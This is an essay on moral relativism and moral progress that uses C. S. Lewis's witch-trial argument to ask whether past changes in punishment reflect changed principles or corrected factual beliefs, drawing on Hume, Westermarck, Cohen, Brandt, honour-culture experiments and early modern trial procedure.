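# Moral relativism, moral progress and mistakes of fact: why verdicts about punishment change

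## The question: did morality change, or only beliefs about the facts?

Societies change their minds about whom to punish and how. English courts once hanged people for witchcraft. Many states once imprisoned or executed men for having sex with men, and many that used to execute murderers have stopped. In each case, one verdict about punishment replaced another. A verdict about punishment is a judgment about who may, must or must not suffer a certain penalty for certain conduct. Relativists cite these changes as evidence that morality itself varies from one society or century to the next. Believers in moral progress cite them as cases of people coming to see right and wrong more clearly. A third, more modest reading is that people kept their moral principles and changed only their factual beliefs, meaning beliefs about how things are that include no judgment about what is right, wrong, good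 or deserved.

C. S. Lewis states the deflationary reading compactly in *Mere Christianity* (1952), his defence of Christian belief. In the chapter "Some Objections", a man points out that the English were putting witches to death three hundred years ago, and asks Lewis whether that was an example of the universal rule of right conduct he had been describing. Lewis answers that we don't execute witches now because we think there are none. If we really believed that some of our neighbours had gained powers by bargaining with the devil and were using them to kill people, drive them mad or spoil the weather, he says, we would agree that if anyone deserved the death penalty, these "filthy quislings" (traitors) did. "There is no difference of moral principle here", he concludes. Lewis grants that ceasing to believe in witches may be a great advance in knowledge, but he sees no moral advance in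 sparing people we do not think exist, just as we would not call a man humane for giving up mousetraps because he believed his house had no mice.

Lewis introduces the passage as an aside. He first gave the chapter as a fifteen-minute BBC talk on 3 September 1941, according to the Gospel Coalition's *75 Years Ago C. S. Lewis on the BBC A Chronology*. In the first printed version, *Broadcast Talks* (Lewis, 1942), the objector is a listener who wrote in. He becomes a man in conversation in the later book, but the argument hardly changes.

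The objector was right to speak of England "putting witches to death" rather than burning them. The historian Diane Purkiss explains in *Witchcraft* that witchcraft was a felony in English law, and felons were hanged; the Scots strangled witches and then burned the bodies. Elsewhere in Europe, witches were usually burned, as heretics were. A few women in England were also burned, including Mary Lakeland at Ipswich in 1645, but the law prescribed burning for petty treason, which included killing a husband, and not for witchcraft.

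### What the reply is for

The exchange is part of a larger argument. In the opening chapters, which also circulate separately as *Right and Wrong as a Clue to the Meaning of the Universe*, Lewis defends what he calls the Law of Human Nature, a standard of decent behaviour that people everywhere know and nobody fully keeps. He denies the obvious objection that different civilisations have had quite different moralities. He says people have disagreed about whether they owe unselfishness to their family, their countrymen or everyone, but no people has admired selfishness. They have also disagreed about whether a man may have one wife or four, but have agreed that he may not have any woman he likes. This is a large claim, and the evidence for it is thin. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *C. S. Lewis as a moral philosopher*, a sympathetic essay, concedes that it needed plenty of justification in the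 1940s and needs more today.

"Some Objections" answers the claim that morality is only a social convention learned through education. Lewis replies that children also learn the multiplication table at school, and nobody thinks that makes it a convention. He gives two reasons for classing morality with arithmetic rather than with conventions such as which side of the road to drive on. First, moralities differ only modestly, whereas mere conventions can differ to any extent. Second, people rank moralities, preferring Christian morality to Nazi morality and thinking that some reformers understood right and wrong better than their neighbours did. Lewis argues that ranking two moralities means measuring both against a standard separate from either, so anyone who believes in moral progress has already admitted a "Real Morality" independent of opinion. Similarly, he says, one person's idea of New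 York can be truer than another's only because both ideas are about a real city, rather than a town each person has imagined.

Executing people for witchcraft, which modern law does not recognise as an offence, looks like strong evidence against the claim that moralities differ only modestly. Lewis tries to explain the difference as one of information. His reply also means that the end of the executions was not a moral improvement, although a page earlier he used the existence of such improvements to argue for his independent standard. He accepts this openly, which is the point of the mousetraps, and his argument survives because it needs only some changes to have been improvements. Still, neither relativists nor believers in moral progress can use a change as an example if it rests on facts alone.

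### The reply in numbered steps

Laid out as an argument, the reply has three premises and two conclusions.

(1) The executioners believed that witches existed and did grave harm.

(2) Anyone who believed this would think that witches deserved death.

(3) We do not execute witches because we do not believe in them.

(4) So no moral principle has changed.

(5) So stopping was an advance in knowledge, not in morality.

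The argument relies on a simple model in which people reach a verdict by combining a moral principle with a factual belief. A moral principle is a general claim about what is right, wrong or deserved, for instance that whoever murders by secret means deserves death. Applying it to a particular woman requires a factual belief, for instance that she murdered her neighbour's child by secret means. Together they imply that she deserves death. If the factual belief is removed, the verdict no longer follows, but the principle is unchanged. Similarly, the man with the mousetraps has not softened his attitude to mice, and he would presumably set the traps again if he found droppings.

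This is a factual-error explanation, on which two parties reach different moral verdicts because at least one of them is wrong about the facts, not because their principles differ. Lewis was writing for a popular audience, but academic philosophers use the same kind of explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) describes a common objection to the idea that societies disagree deeply about morals: they may be applying a shared value, such as concern for human welfare, to circumstances that differ or that they understand differently. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* gives the example of a taboo on homosexuality, which may rest on the belief that homosexuality leads to eternal damnation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) includes the case of people who may disagree about the death penalty because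 they hold different beliefs about its effects. In each case, the factual explanation has to be the best explanation of the disagreement, not just a possible one, and telling a factual disagreement from a moral one requires separate tests.

Different kinds of evidence bear on the numbered steps. Step (1) is a claim about what judges, jurors and accusers thought, and historians can look for evidence of it in the records. Step (2) is a claim about what people, whether modern or seventeenth-century, would think if they held certain beliefs. Lewis's wording is slightly more guarded than (2), since he says that witches would deserve death *if anyone did*, and an opponent of all capital punishment could agree to that.

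Step (3) is a causal claim. Lewis states it in the present tense, as the reason we do not execute witches, but (5) is about the people who gave up the practice. So (3) supports (5) only if those people stopped the hangings because they had already stopped believing in witches. Step (4) should follow from the premises together. If the old belief would lead us to the old verdict, and only that belief has gone, then we do not need a change of principle to explain the new verdict. Step (5) also assumes, though Lewis does not state it, that a moral advance must involve some change in people's morals, not just better results.

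### Relativism, realism and progress

"Moral relativism" refers to several claims, and Lewis's reply bears directly on only one of them, descriptive relativism, which is the claim that people or societies differ in their basic moral principles. For example, two societies might agree about what a blasphemer said and what harm his words did, but disagree about whether he deserves to die for them. If such disagreements are common and fundamental, descriptive relativism is true. According to step (4), the case of the witches is not one of them.

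Metaethical relativism holds that moral judgments are true or false only relative to the standards of some person or group. On this view, the judgment that a thief deserves to hang may be true relative to the standards of eighteenth-century England and false relative to those of Britain now, and there is no further fact about which is correct. Relativists differ over whose standards count. Most use the standards of the person making the judgment, so a modern reader who calls the hanging wrong speaks truly by modern standards. Agent relativists use the standards of the people being judged, so the same reader would have to ask what the hangman's own society allowed.

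According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers generally agree that descriptive relativism would not by itself establish metaethical relativism, because evidence and reasoning might settle even widespread disagreements. But most arguments for metaethical relativism start from moral disagreement and would be hard to defend without it. Some need radical moral disagreement, the kind that would remain if everyone were well informed and reasoned well. A disagreement that disappears once people learn that there are no witches does not support these arguments.

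David Wong (1998), in *Moral relativism*, defines normative relativism as the doctrine that it is morally wrong to pass judgment on, or interfere with, the moral practices of people whose morality differs from one's own. Someone who held this view would object if a government condemned another country for stoning adulterers or pressed it to stop. Most philosophers think this tolerance does not follow from the other forms of relativism, though people often suppose it does.

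Moral realists reject metaethical relativism. They think that moral claims are meant to report facts, and that some of them are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) treats this as common ground among realists and notes that some accounts also hold that moral facts are independent of human thought and practice. Lewis's "Real Morality" includes this independence, holding that some moral judgments are true whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. This is the version of realism that matters for old punishments. On this view, if hanging a harmless woman over a neighbour's dead cow is unjust, then it was unjust in 1600, even if everybody in the courtroom thought otherwise.

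The term "moral change" doesn't imply improvement or decline. It applies to a society that stops branding thieves and to one that resumes the practice. Moral progress is moral change for the better. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell therefore hold that any claim of improvement says both that a change happened and that it was for the better. Their list of likely cases includes the abolition of the cruellest punishments, and they also count it as progress when people rightly come to see same-sex relations as permissible.

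Buchanan and Powell add that an improvement is moral progress in the fullest sense only if it comes about through people's moral capacities, such as their reasoning and motives, or improves those capacities. If a natural change in the environment had wiped out the germs behind the great infectious diseases, the world would have become morally better, but it would be odd to call that moral progress. Similarly, suppose a king stops breaking criminals on the wheel only because he can no longer pay the executioner. Fewer people die in agony, but nobody's morals have improved. Buchanan and Powell also allow a weaker sense of "progress" in which this change would count. The end of the witch executions could be a similar case. It spared innocent people, but whether it was also moral progress in the fullest sense depends on why it happened, which is the question in step (3).

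Not everyone agrees with Lewis that progress requires an independent standard. Realists tend to see moral progress as the discovery of moral truths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress* contrasts this view with that of pragmatists such as Philip Kitcher, who see morality as a way of solving the problems of living together, and progress as getting better at solving them. Kitcher speaks of progress *from* rather than progress *to*. On this account, abolishing a punishment could be progress because it ends something that the people subject to it had reason to resent, and the explanation does not appeal to an independent moral truth. Critics often object that metaethical relativists have no basis for calling one society better than another. Most relativists answer that such comparisons do not need a foundation outside every standard.

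### Three separate questions

The objector asked Lewis one question, but the witches raise three, and an answer to one does not settle the others.

Lewis explains in one sentence why the verdict changed. The evidence for such an explanation is historical and psychological, and the explanation may differ for witchcraft, homosexuality and the death penalty. Beliefs and principles may also both have changed, each influencing the other.

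The executioners' mistake might justify what they did or only excuse it. A justification is a reason why an act was right or permissible. An excuse is a reason to blame someone less, or not at all, for an act that was wrong. A judge who hangs an innocent woman because he honestly believes she killed a child by magic may well have an excuse. If he also has a justification, that is alarming, because it seems that a sufficiently terrible false belief could then make any act right. Lewis does not discuss this question. When he says that witches would deserve death, he means witches as their accusers imagined them, not the women who were actually hanged. In the next printed talk, he says of human failings in general that he is seeking the truth and is not concerned with blame for the moment.

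Less follows for relativism and moral progress than Lewis's listeners might have supposed. A metaethical relativist can accept every step from (1) to (5) and add that the principle we share with the executioners is true only relative to standards that both societies happen to hold. A realist can reject (4) and maintain that modern principles are better than those of a seventeenth-century judge. Someone who accepts the reply about witches may still find radical disagreement over whether murderers deserve to die. If the reply works, the relativist loses one example, and how much that matters depends on how many of the others can be answered in the same way.

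## How to tell a moral disagreement from a factual one

To extend Lewis's reply to other punishments, we need a way to tell whether two parties disagree about the facts or about right and wrong. We cannot tell from their verdicts alone. Suppose one magistrate would send a thief to prison and another would fine him. Both may think that a sentence should make the thief less likely to steal again, and disagree only about whether prison does that. Or they may agree about the effects of prison and disagree about whether a thief deserves prison.

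Agreement can mislead in the same way. Two people may both oppose hanging murderers, one because courts sometimes convict the innocent and the other because she thinks nobody may kill a prisoner. Their principles differ, and they would disagree about hanging if courts stopped making mistakes. To find out what people really disagree about, we have to separate the principles from the factual beliefs in each person's reasoning. Philosophers and psychologists have been trying to do this since at least the eighteenth century.

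### Hume and Westermarck

In *A Dialogue* (1751), David Hume has a traveller named Palamedes describe a country called Fourli and its most admired citizen, Alcheic. Alcheic has married his sister and courts a male student. He has killed his own child, and he joined twenty or thirty others in stabbing to death a friend who had once saved his life. Fourli is ancient Athens in disguise, though the stabbing is based on the murder of Julius Caesar. Palamedes concludes that moral judgments rest chiefly on fashion, custom and law.

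Hume's narrator disagrees, arguing that people everywhere praise a quality because they find it useful or agreeable, either to the person who has it or to others. Their conclusions differ, but better reasoning and wider experience can correct the mistaken ones. He compares this to the Rhine and the Rhone, which rise in the same mountain and are moved by the same gravity, but flow in opposite directions because the ground slopes differently. An Athenian father who left a newborn to die, he says, would have explained that he loved the child and thought the poverty it would inherit a worse evil than a death it could not dread or feel. The Athenians praised tyrannicide because they saw no other way to recover their liberty from a man who had put himself above the law. They would have changed their minds if someone had proved to them the "great inconveniences" of assassination.

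Hume thinks some moral differences involve no mistake. Luxury that would ruin a Swiss may encourage industry in an Englishman, so Berne and London can reasonably have different laws without either being wrong about the facts. He also allows that nations choose between goods that are hard to combine, as the French do when they give up some marital fidelity for an easy social life. *Universal Moral Standards and the Problem of Cultural Relativism* (2013), a study of the essay, identifies four kinds of disagreement in it. In the first, one side is wrong. In the second, the principles are too imprecise to leave only one acceptable view. The third concerns matters of taste that have no moral importance, and the fourth comes from what Hume calls "artificial lives".

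His examples of artificial lives are Diogenes, the Greek philosopher who tried to need nothing and nobody, and Pascal, the French Christian who cultivated contempt for himself and sought out suffering. Both were widely admired in their own times, and Palamedes asks what common standard could explain that. The narrator answers that an experiment that works in air may fail in a vacuum. When people leave ordinary life because of religious superstition or philosophical enthusiasm, nobody can predict what they will approve of. This is a large exception when studying old punishments, since religious belief lay behind many of them.

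In *Ethical Relativity*, the Finnish sociologist Edward Westermarck (1932) treated religious belief as another factual cause of moral variation, and an especially powerful one. He thought that people who practised human sacrifice usually believed that a god threatened many lives and would accept one instead. He considered this an absurd "method of life-insurance", but hardly crueller than sending thousands of soldiers to die for their country. Christian rulers believed that a king had a duty to avenge God's anger, and Westermarck says this belief helped greatly to make their penal codes severe. Other customs arose from circumstances. Nomadic hunters killed or abandoned aged parents who could not keep up, and some peoples continued the practice after they had grown rich enough to stop, partly out of habit. Although Westermarck was a relativist, he conceded that moral differences with these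 causes don't count against the objectivity of morals.

Westermarck then looked for differences that such causes do not explain. Athens punished the intentional killing of a citizen with death and confiscation of property, but that of a non-citizen only with exile. In England, bull-baiting was still legal in 1824, when Robert Peel argued in Parliament against banning it. Westermarck grants that new ideas, including a more vivid understanding of animals' suffering, helped change how people treated them. But he thinks both differences depend mainly on how far people's sympathies extend and how strong they are. A brave man and a coward may judge a danger equally accurately and feel different amounts of fear. In the same way, he says, people with the same beliefs about an act may feel different degrees of indignation, and further information will not remove the difference.

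Westermarck's claim that some moral differences remain after factual causes are accounted for is harder to establish than the factual causes he lists. The Athenian penalties show that citizens' lives counted for more in law than foreigners' lives, but they do not show what Athenians believed about foreigners. Perhaps Athenians thought that foreigners were dangerous, or that a foreigner's death did less harm to the city. Westermarck infers a difference of feeling partly because he already holds that moral judgments express emotions.

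### Duncker and Asch on what an act means

The Gestalt psychologist Karl Duncker thought that relativists often compared verdicts on two different things. In "Ethical Relativity?" (1939), he applied to moral judgment the Gestalt idea that people perceive things as parts of a whole situation. Ragsdale, in *Beyond Relativism and Absolutism*, recounts his example of lending at interest, which people in biblical times condemned as the sin of usury and people today accept. In the ancient world, borrowers were usually in desperate need, so a lender who charged interest was exploiting them. Under capitalism, a borrower often uses the money to make a profit, so it seems fair for the lender to get a share. Duncker says that money-lending has a different meaning in each case, and that people are valuing those different meanings rather than disagreeing about usury.

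In 1952, the social psychologist Solomon Asch developed the hypothesis that the relation between meaning and value does not vary, so two people who understand an act in the same way will value it in the same way. He pointed out that a relativist would have to prove that people can attach opposed evaluations "to the identical situation". An investigator who finds that some societies approve of lending at interest, or of killing one's parents, and others disapprove still has to show that they have the same act in mind.

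This demand is useful, but it can become impossible to meet. If the "meaning" of an act includes its being cruel, or an insult to God, then meaning and value will always vary together, because the meaning already contains the verdict. Ragsdale asked people to interpret the values they had ranked on a standard questionnaire, and the "equality" that one person put first was very different from the "equality" that another put last. He takes this as evidence for Duncker, but we would also expect it if people who dislike equality describe it in unattractive terms because they dislike it. Duncker's hypothesis can be tested only on descriptions of the act that both parties would accept before they judge it.

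### Cohen on facts and principles

G. A. Cohen, a political philosopher at Oxford, argued in "Facts and Principles" (2003) that something must remain of a person's morality after removing all their factual beliefs. He used "principle" to mean a general directive about what people ought or ought not to do, and "fact" to mean any other truth that someone might reasonably think supports a principle.

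Johannsen (2016), in *Explanation and Justification*, explains the argument through Cohen's own example. Suppose you think people should keep their promises because those who receive promises need to rely on them to pursue their projects. This fact supports your principle only if you also think that people should help others pursue their projects. Kofman (2012), in *How Insensitive*, continues the example with a factual reason you might give for this second principle, which is that helping people in this way shows respect for rational beings who can plan their lives. That reason works only if you also think such beings deserve respect. Every time you cite a fact, you rely on a further principle to explain why it matters, and Cohen expected this to end after about five steps.

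The general argument has three premises, which Mandle (2009), in *Cohen on Rescuing Justice from the Facts (ch.6)*, takes from the later book version.

(1) Whenever a fact supports a principle, something explains why it does.

(2) The explanation invokes or implies a more ultimate principle, which the person could go on holding even if she stopped believing the fact.

(3) The series of more ultimate principles does not go on for ever.

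It follows that anyone who is clear about what her principles are and why she holds them has at least one principle that rests on no fact. Cohen defended (2) mainly by challenging his critics to find a counterexample. Johannsen, following David Miller, gives a better reason. A statement of fact does not by itself entail a statement about what anyone should do, so an argument for such a statement also needs a premise about what matters.

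In *Facts, Principles and the Third Man*, Lea Ypi (2012) objects that if everything that supports a principle needs an explanation, then the ultimate principle needs one too, and the series never ends. Johannsen replies that we ask for a further principle to complete an inference. Once the premises entail the conclusion, the inference is complete, although someone may still ask whether the premises are true.

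Another objection is that agreement on fact-free principles is too easy to find. Kofman points out that if someone holds a principle P because of a fact F, we can always rewrite it as "If F, then P". The rewritten principle depends on no fact, since a person can accept it whether or not F is true, but it does not explain why F should matter. Suppose a lawmaker stones adulterers because he believes that adultery brings plague on the city. A modern reader might accept that *if* adultery did this, the city should punish it severely. They now share a fact-free principle, but the reader accepts it because she wants to stop the plague, while the lawmaker may also think that adulterers deserve to die. To know whether they agree, we need to know why each of them accepts the principle.

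If Cohen is right, some moral principles do not depend on facts, so a disagreement about them can only be moral. His argument does not show whether different societies share these principles. To find out, we need evidence about what people would conclude if their factual beliefs were different.

### Two tests

A counterfactual test provides some of this evidence. We change the factual belief that supposedly explains a person's verdict, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the verdict changes. If it does, the verdict depended on the belief; otherwise, the person has some other basis for the verdict.

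The test can run in two directions. Lewis added a belief when he said that we would want witches dead if we believed in them. We can also take the belief away from someone who has it and see whether she gives up the punishment. The two results can differ. A modern reader who would execute real witches may have the same principle as a judge of 1600, but the judge may also have had a second reason for the hanging that he would have kept after he stopped believing in witchcraft.

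The test can also be misleading when someone has two factual reasons for a verdict. Suppose a judge hangs forgers because he believes that hanging deters forgery and that God commands it, and he would regard either reason as enough. If we remove only the belief about deterrence, he still hangs forgers, and we may wrongly conclude that his verdict does not rest on factual beliefs. We have to remove both beliefs together. It is also hard to hold everything else fixed, since a man who stops believing that God commands an execution will probably change his mind about much else.

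People's own reports of what they would think are not always reliable either, partly because many of the reasons they give are post hoc rationalisations that did not produce the judgment, as Nicholas Smyth (2019) emphasises in *Moral disagreement and non-moral ignorance*. It is also harder to know what one would think when the supposition is remote. Mandle quotes Cohen's admission that it is "bewildering" to ask what principles we would affirm for adults who lived for only twenty-four hours. A world of real witches is less strange than that, but few people have settled views about it.

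The other test, the ideal-information test, is whether a disagreement is radical, meaning that it would outlast good information and good reasoning on all sides. This test removes every relevant error at once, whereas the counterfactual test changes selected beliefs. It also covers more than mistakes of fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists self-interest, prejudice, lack of imagination and insufficient reflection among the things that may distort moral judgment. A slave-owner might know all the facts about slavery and defend it because he profits from it. Factual error would not explain his disagreement with an abolitionist, but the disagreement would not be radical if it would disappear once he stopped thinking about his income. So a disagreement that factual error does not explain is not necessarily radical.

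### Beliefs that only sound factual

Both tests depend on telling factual beliefs from moral ones, and Smyth argues that philosophers often get this wrong. He calls a concept "covertly moral" if it sounds factual but people apply it partly on moral grounds. His first example is "person". People usually decide what to call a person partly by considering how we may treat it. If so, the dispute over whether a fetus is a person is a moral one. It can look like a factual dispute that a good definition would settle, because both sides of the abortion debate agree that it is seriously wrong to kill a person. Ragsdale does what Smyth warns against when he applies Duncker's analysis to abortion, because he treats the belief that a fetus is "fully human" as part of the factual context from which the verdict follows.

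Smyth makes the same argument about "human". Many philosophers have thought that racists share our principle that all humans are morally equal, and go wrong because they falsely believe that some people are less than human. Smyth's evidence against this comes from Peter the Venerable, a twelfth-century French abbot, who told the Jews that he doubted whether a Jew could really be human. Peter also demanded to know how long they would refuse to believe the truth, so he can't have thought that they lacked the basic intellectual capacities that distinguish people from animals. He called them inhuman because they denied that Jesus was the Son of God. They did deny it, so the only factual belief he relied on was true. Explaining his hostility by his belief that Jews were subhuman therefore explains one moral view by another.

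One abbot's rhetoric does not show how most people have used the word "human", and some claims of inferiority do have factual content. Aristotle defended certain forms of slavery, and Ralph Wedgwood, whom Smyth quotes, reads him as believing that non-Greeks were so mentally inferior that slavery was in their own interests. Evidence about people's mental abilities bears on that belief in a way it does not bear on Peter's. Smyth would add that we still need to show that the belief produced Aristotle's view of slavery and did not merely accompany it.

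One remedy is to replace the suspect word with a description both sides would accept as neutral, and see whether they still disagree. Peter and a modern reader would agree that "denies that Jesus is the Son of God" applied to the Jews but disagree about what followed from it, so their disagreement is moral. "Cannot manage his own affairs" is also fairly neutral, but Aristotle and a modern reader would disagree about whom it describes. The word "interests" needs more care, because people with different ideas of a good life may disagree about what is in someone's interests even when they agree about his abilities.

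The same check applies to formally valid arguments. Johannsen repeats an example from Robert Jubb: everyone who is evil should be killed, everyone under six feet tall is evil, and so everyone under six feet tall should be killed. The second premise is a moral judgment, even though it has the position and grammar of a factual claim, because calling people evil condemns them. Measuring people can only establish who is under six feet tall.

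### Weights, and what ideal judges would think

People can also agree on the facts and the principles but disagree about how much each principle matters. Two legislators might both want to prevent murders and avoid executing innocent people, and accept the same estimates of how many murders the death penalty prevents and how many innocent people it kills. One might vote to keep it and the other to abolish it, because they give different weights to the two aims. They could go on disagreeing however much more they learned about the death penalty.

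It's not obvious whether these legislators share their principles. If a principle is a consideration that counts for or against something, they do, but then their principles don't settle the verdict when considerations conflict. Kofman argues that any plausible principle has unstated exceptions, and that each exception gives some other principle priority in certain circumstances. On this view, the weights are part of the principles, so the legislators have different principles. I think this is the better way to count principles here, because the difference in weights is enough to produce different verdicts and isn't a disagreement about the facts. The difference may still be small. Westermarck observes that everyone agrees some self-sacrifice is sometimes a duty, although no general rule can fix how much.

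Nobody can observe the result of the ideal-information test. Smyth notes that if the rightness of an act depends on all its consequences, a fully informed judge would have to know them up to the end of the universe. We have no idea what such a judge would believe. Smyth concludes that disagreement among actual people is no evidence either way about whether ideal judges would disagree. He prefers to ask what real people think under reasonably favourable conditions.

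Even then, people can argue about which conditions are favourable. The utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick told Westermarck that moral opinions would agree if people had enough insight into the facts and their moral consciousness were "sufficiently developed". Westermarck replies in his book that "sufficiently developed" in practice means agreeing with the speaker. Some philosophers treat their own profession as a less partisan sample, since moral philosophers know one another's arguments and have had time to think. Utilitarians and Kantians still disagree about what makes acts right. But the Stanford Encyclopedia reports that Derek Parfit thought it too early to draw conclusions from this, because people had not been doing secular moral philosophy for very long.

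### The Hopi and their animals

The best evidence for a moral difference without factual error would be a case where an investigator looked for a relevant factual difference and found none. The philosopher Richard Brandt tried to provide such a case in *Hopi Ethics* (1954), based on his fieldwork among the Hopi of Arizona. He found that Hopi children sometimes caught birds and played with them on a string, so roughly that the birds seldom lived long, and that the adults did not object. Many white Americans would have thought this wrong.

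Brandt looked for a factual belief that would explain the difference, such as a Hopi belief that birds felt no pain or that animals were rewarded in the afterlife for their suffering. He found none. As far as he could tell, the Hopi thought that animals could feel pain, just as his American readers did. He concluded that the two groups differed in their basic moral attitudes. This is a form of the counterfactual test. If the Hopi already shared the Americans' beliefs about birds, giving them those beliefs would not have changed their verdict.

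Michele Moody-Adams criticised this kind of inference in *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997), using Duncker's idea that acts have situational meanings, which come from the way of life they belong to. An outsider therefore cannot easily be sure that he and his informants are judging the same thing. Brandt checked the beliefs that occurred to him, but he may have missed the relevant one. Moody-Adams also doubts that a culture is a single unit with one moral view. Smyth replies that this doubt matters little, because disagreement among individuals is enough to raise the philosophical problem.

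The worry about meaning is more serious, but it counts against both sides. If fieldwork cannot show that two groups understand an act in the same way, it also cannot show that they understand it differently, so it supports Duncker no more than it supports Brandt. A more moderate conclusion is that Brandt provided some evidence of a moral difference, because he checked the most obvious factual explanations and they failed. The evidence would be stronger if he had compared like with like. Many Americans in the 1950s hunted for sport, and they too believed that animals feel pain.

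### Honour in the American South

John Doris, Alexandra Plakias and Stephen Stich have used more recent research, by the social psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen, to argue that some moral disagreement is radical. Nisbett and Cohen asked why certain kinds of violence were more common among white people in the American South than in the North. They explained this by saying that the South has a culture of honour, which permits a harsh response even to a minor insult. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they traced this culture to settlers whose ancestors had lived by herding, in Scotland for example. Herds are easy to steal, and a reputation for violent retaliation helped deter thieves.

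In experiments published in 1996, Cohen, Nisbett and two colleagues studied white male students at the University of Michigan who came from the North or the South. They sent each student down a narrow corridor, where a man working for the experimenters bumped into some of them and called them an "asshole". The experimenters measured cortisol, a hormone associated with stress, in the students' saliva before and after. It rose by 79 per cent in southerners who had been insulted and by 42 per cent in southerners who had not. Among northerners the rises were 33 and 39 per cent, so the insult made little difference to them. In another experiment, a very large man walked straight towards the student in a corridor too narrow for both. Southerners who had not been insulted stepped aside when he was about 108 inches away, while those who had been insulted waited until he was about 37 inches away.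 The insult had much less effect on northerners.

These results concern stress and behaviour, and a man might get angry at an insult while believing that it would be wrong to hit anyone. Another of Cohen and Nisbett's studies comes closer to measuring moral judgement. They wrote to hundreds of employers around the country, posing as a job applicant with a criminal record. In some letters the applicant had killed a man who boasted in a bar of sleeping with his fiancée and then challenged him to a fight. In others he had stolen cars because he needed money. Employers in the South and West replied more sympathetically to the killer than northern employers did, although they had all read the same account of the crime. Replies to the thief showed no such difference.

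Doris and his colleagues argue that neither ignorance of the facts nor the other obvious distortions plausibly explain this difference. They present it as a good candidate for radical disagreement, though they admit that the case is tentative. Different factual beliefs may still explain it. Southerners might believe that a man who ignores an insult will be treated worse later, and where they live this might be true. That would fit Hume's account of Berne and London, in which people share the same principles but live in different circumstances. Mark Collier, in *The Humean Approach to Moral Diversity*, defends Hume's approach and claims that sceptics have not found a single case it can't explain. This factual explanation is less convincing for students in Michigan, who had no herds to protect and were unlikely to meet the man in the corridor again. The old circumstances may explain how the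 attitude began, even if people who have it now don't believe that those circumstances still hold.

The most common reply to Doris and his colleagues is that the southerners and northerners had not reflected enough. This reply does not rely on any disagreement about facts. Smyth quotes Simon Fitzpatrick, who says that people absorb the norms of their group unconsciously and rarely examine the judgments that result. If the two groups did examine their judgments, they might come to agree. They would work back and forth between their particular judgments, general principles and other beliefs until everything fitted together, which philosophers call the method of reflective equilibrium. Nisbett and Cohen did not ask anyone to do this, so we cannot tell from their results whether the difference would remain afterward.

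This is a fair objection to calling the disagreement radical. But it applies to almost any disagreement, because hardly anyone has gone through the process, and the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that philosophers describe the method so vaguely that it's hard to tell whether a given person has. The objection also doesn't make the disagreement a factual one. If northern and southern employers would agree after enough reflection, some of them would have to change their minds about how much an insult excuses, even though they already had the facts of the killing right.

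## The separate judgments inside a verdict about punishment

A verdict about punishment usually contains several judgments, and the tests for telling factual from moral disagreement have to take them one at a time. A judge who thought that a certain woman should burn as a witch accepted at least six things:

- Witchcraft happens.
- It is wrong, and courts should punish it.
- This woman practised it.
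- The proof against her is good enough to convict.
- Witches deserve death.
- Burning is a permissible way to kill them.

Someone who rejects any of these will reject the judge's verdict, though perhaps only because they think the woman should be hanged rather than burned. Lewis's reply concerns the belief that witchcraft happens. If nobody practises witchcraft, the case against her fails whatever we think about proof, desert or burning. Because disbelief in witchcraft is enough to clear her, it makes Lewis's explanation look complete and can hide other disagreements. A modern reader might also disagree with the judge about the proof and the burning, and never notice.

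Even the wrongness of witchcraft is less simple than Lewis suggests. *Taxes, Lawyers, and the Decline of Witch Trials in France* (Johnson and Koyama 2014) divides the crime into *maleficia*, or harm by supernatural means, and diabolism, or dealings with the devil. Jacques Jean Thiébaud of Montbéliard faced both charges in 1611. His accusers said that he had killed his neighbours' livestock, made people ill and taken the devil as his master. A modern reader who came to believe all this would want to stop him killing livestock. She might still doubt that a court should punish him for serving the devil, and evidence about the livestock would not settle that question. Lewis's imaginary witches have both sold themselves to the devil and killed their neighbours, so it is hard to tell how much of our agreement with him depends on the killing.

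### Would we give a real witch a fair trial?

One objection to Lewis is that even if witches existed and we knew it, we would still not do what the witch-hunters did. We would let the accused defend herself, refuse to torture her, and convict her only on proof beyond reasonable doubt. If we executed her at all, we would not burn her alive in front of a crowd. On this view, the worst thing about the witch trials was how courts treated the accused, and belief in witches is not the main difference between the judges and us.

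Lewis says only that witches would deserve death if anyone did, so he could accept all of this. But the objection weakens his conclusion that no moral principle has changed. If the judges had a lower standard of proof than ours, or gave less weight to the agony of burning, those differences remain even if we agree with them about what witches deserve.

One reply is that the unfair procedure also rested on factual mistakes. People used torture and rumour because they thought these were the best ways to find witches. They may also have thought an ordinary trial unsafe because they didn't know what a witch could do to a jury. This second belief gives the reply little support, because a court could protect the jurors from spells and still hear the defence, just as a modern court can put members of an armed gang behind glass without assuming they are guilty. The claim about finding witches is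 stronger, because sixteenth-century lawyers argued for it openly.

Some writers called witchcraft a *crimen exceptum*, an exceptional crime to which the ordinary rules of procedure did not fully apply. Jean Bodin, one of the leading French jurists of his time, argued in *De la Demonomanie des Sorciers* (1580) that the proof of such crimes is so obscure that under the ordinary rules "not one witch in a million" would be accused or punished. He concluded that a court should never fully acquit an accused witch unless the accuser's slander was "clearer than the sun". The Library of Congress (2023) reports that he wanted judges to use circumstantial evidence, including whether the accused had walked past the home of someone who suddenly fell dead, had quarrelled with that person, or had a witch in the family. Henri Boguet, another French writer on demons, called witchcraft "a crime apart" and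 said that judges could not strictly observe the usual legalities in trying it.

The ordinary rules on torture and testimony were stricter than we might expect. Johnson and Koyama explain that the German criminal code of 1532, the Carolina, treated torture as a way to obtain information that "no innocent person can know" and that investigators could then check. Interrogators were supposed to avoid leading questions and to repeat the torture only a limited number of times. A French ordinance of 1539 also restricted torture. Johnson and Koyama think that witchcraft cases would have been rare if courts had kept to these rules, but many local judges ignored them. Pierre de Lancre, a judge in the French Basque country, relied on the statements of children as young as six. Ordinary criminal courts did not admit such statements, but he thought refusing them would be very dangerous for the state.

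This supports the reply. The judges already accepted that courts need good evidence and that torture can make innocent people confess. They made an exception for a crime they believed to be unusually well hidden and unusually dangerous. The crime did not exist, so they were wrong on both points.

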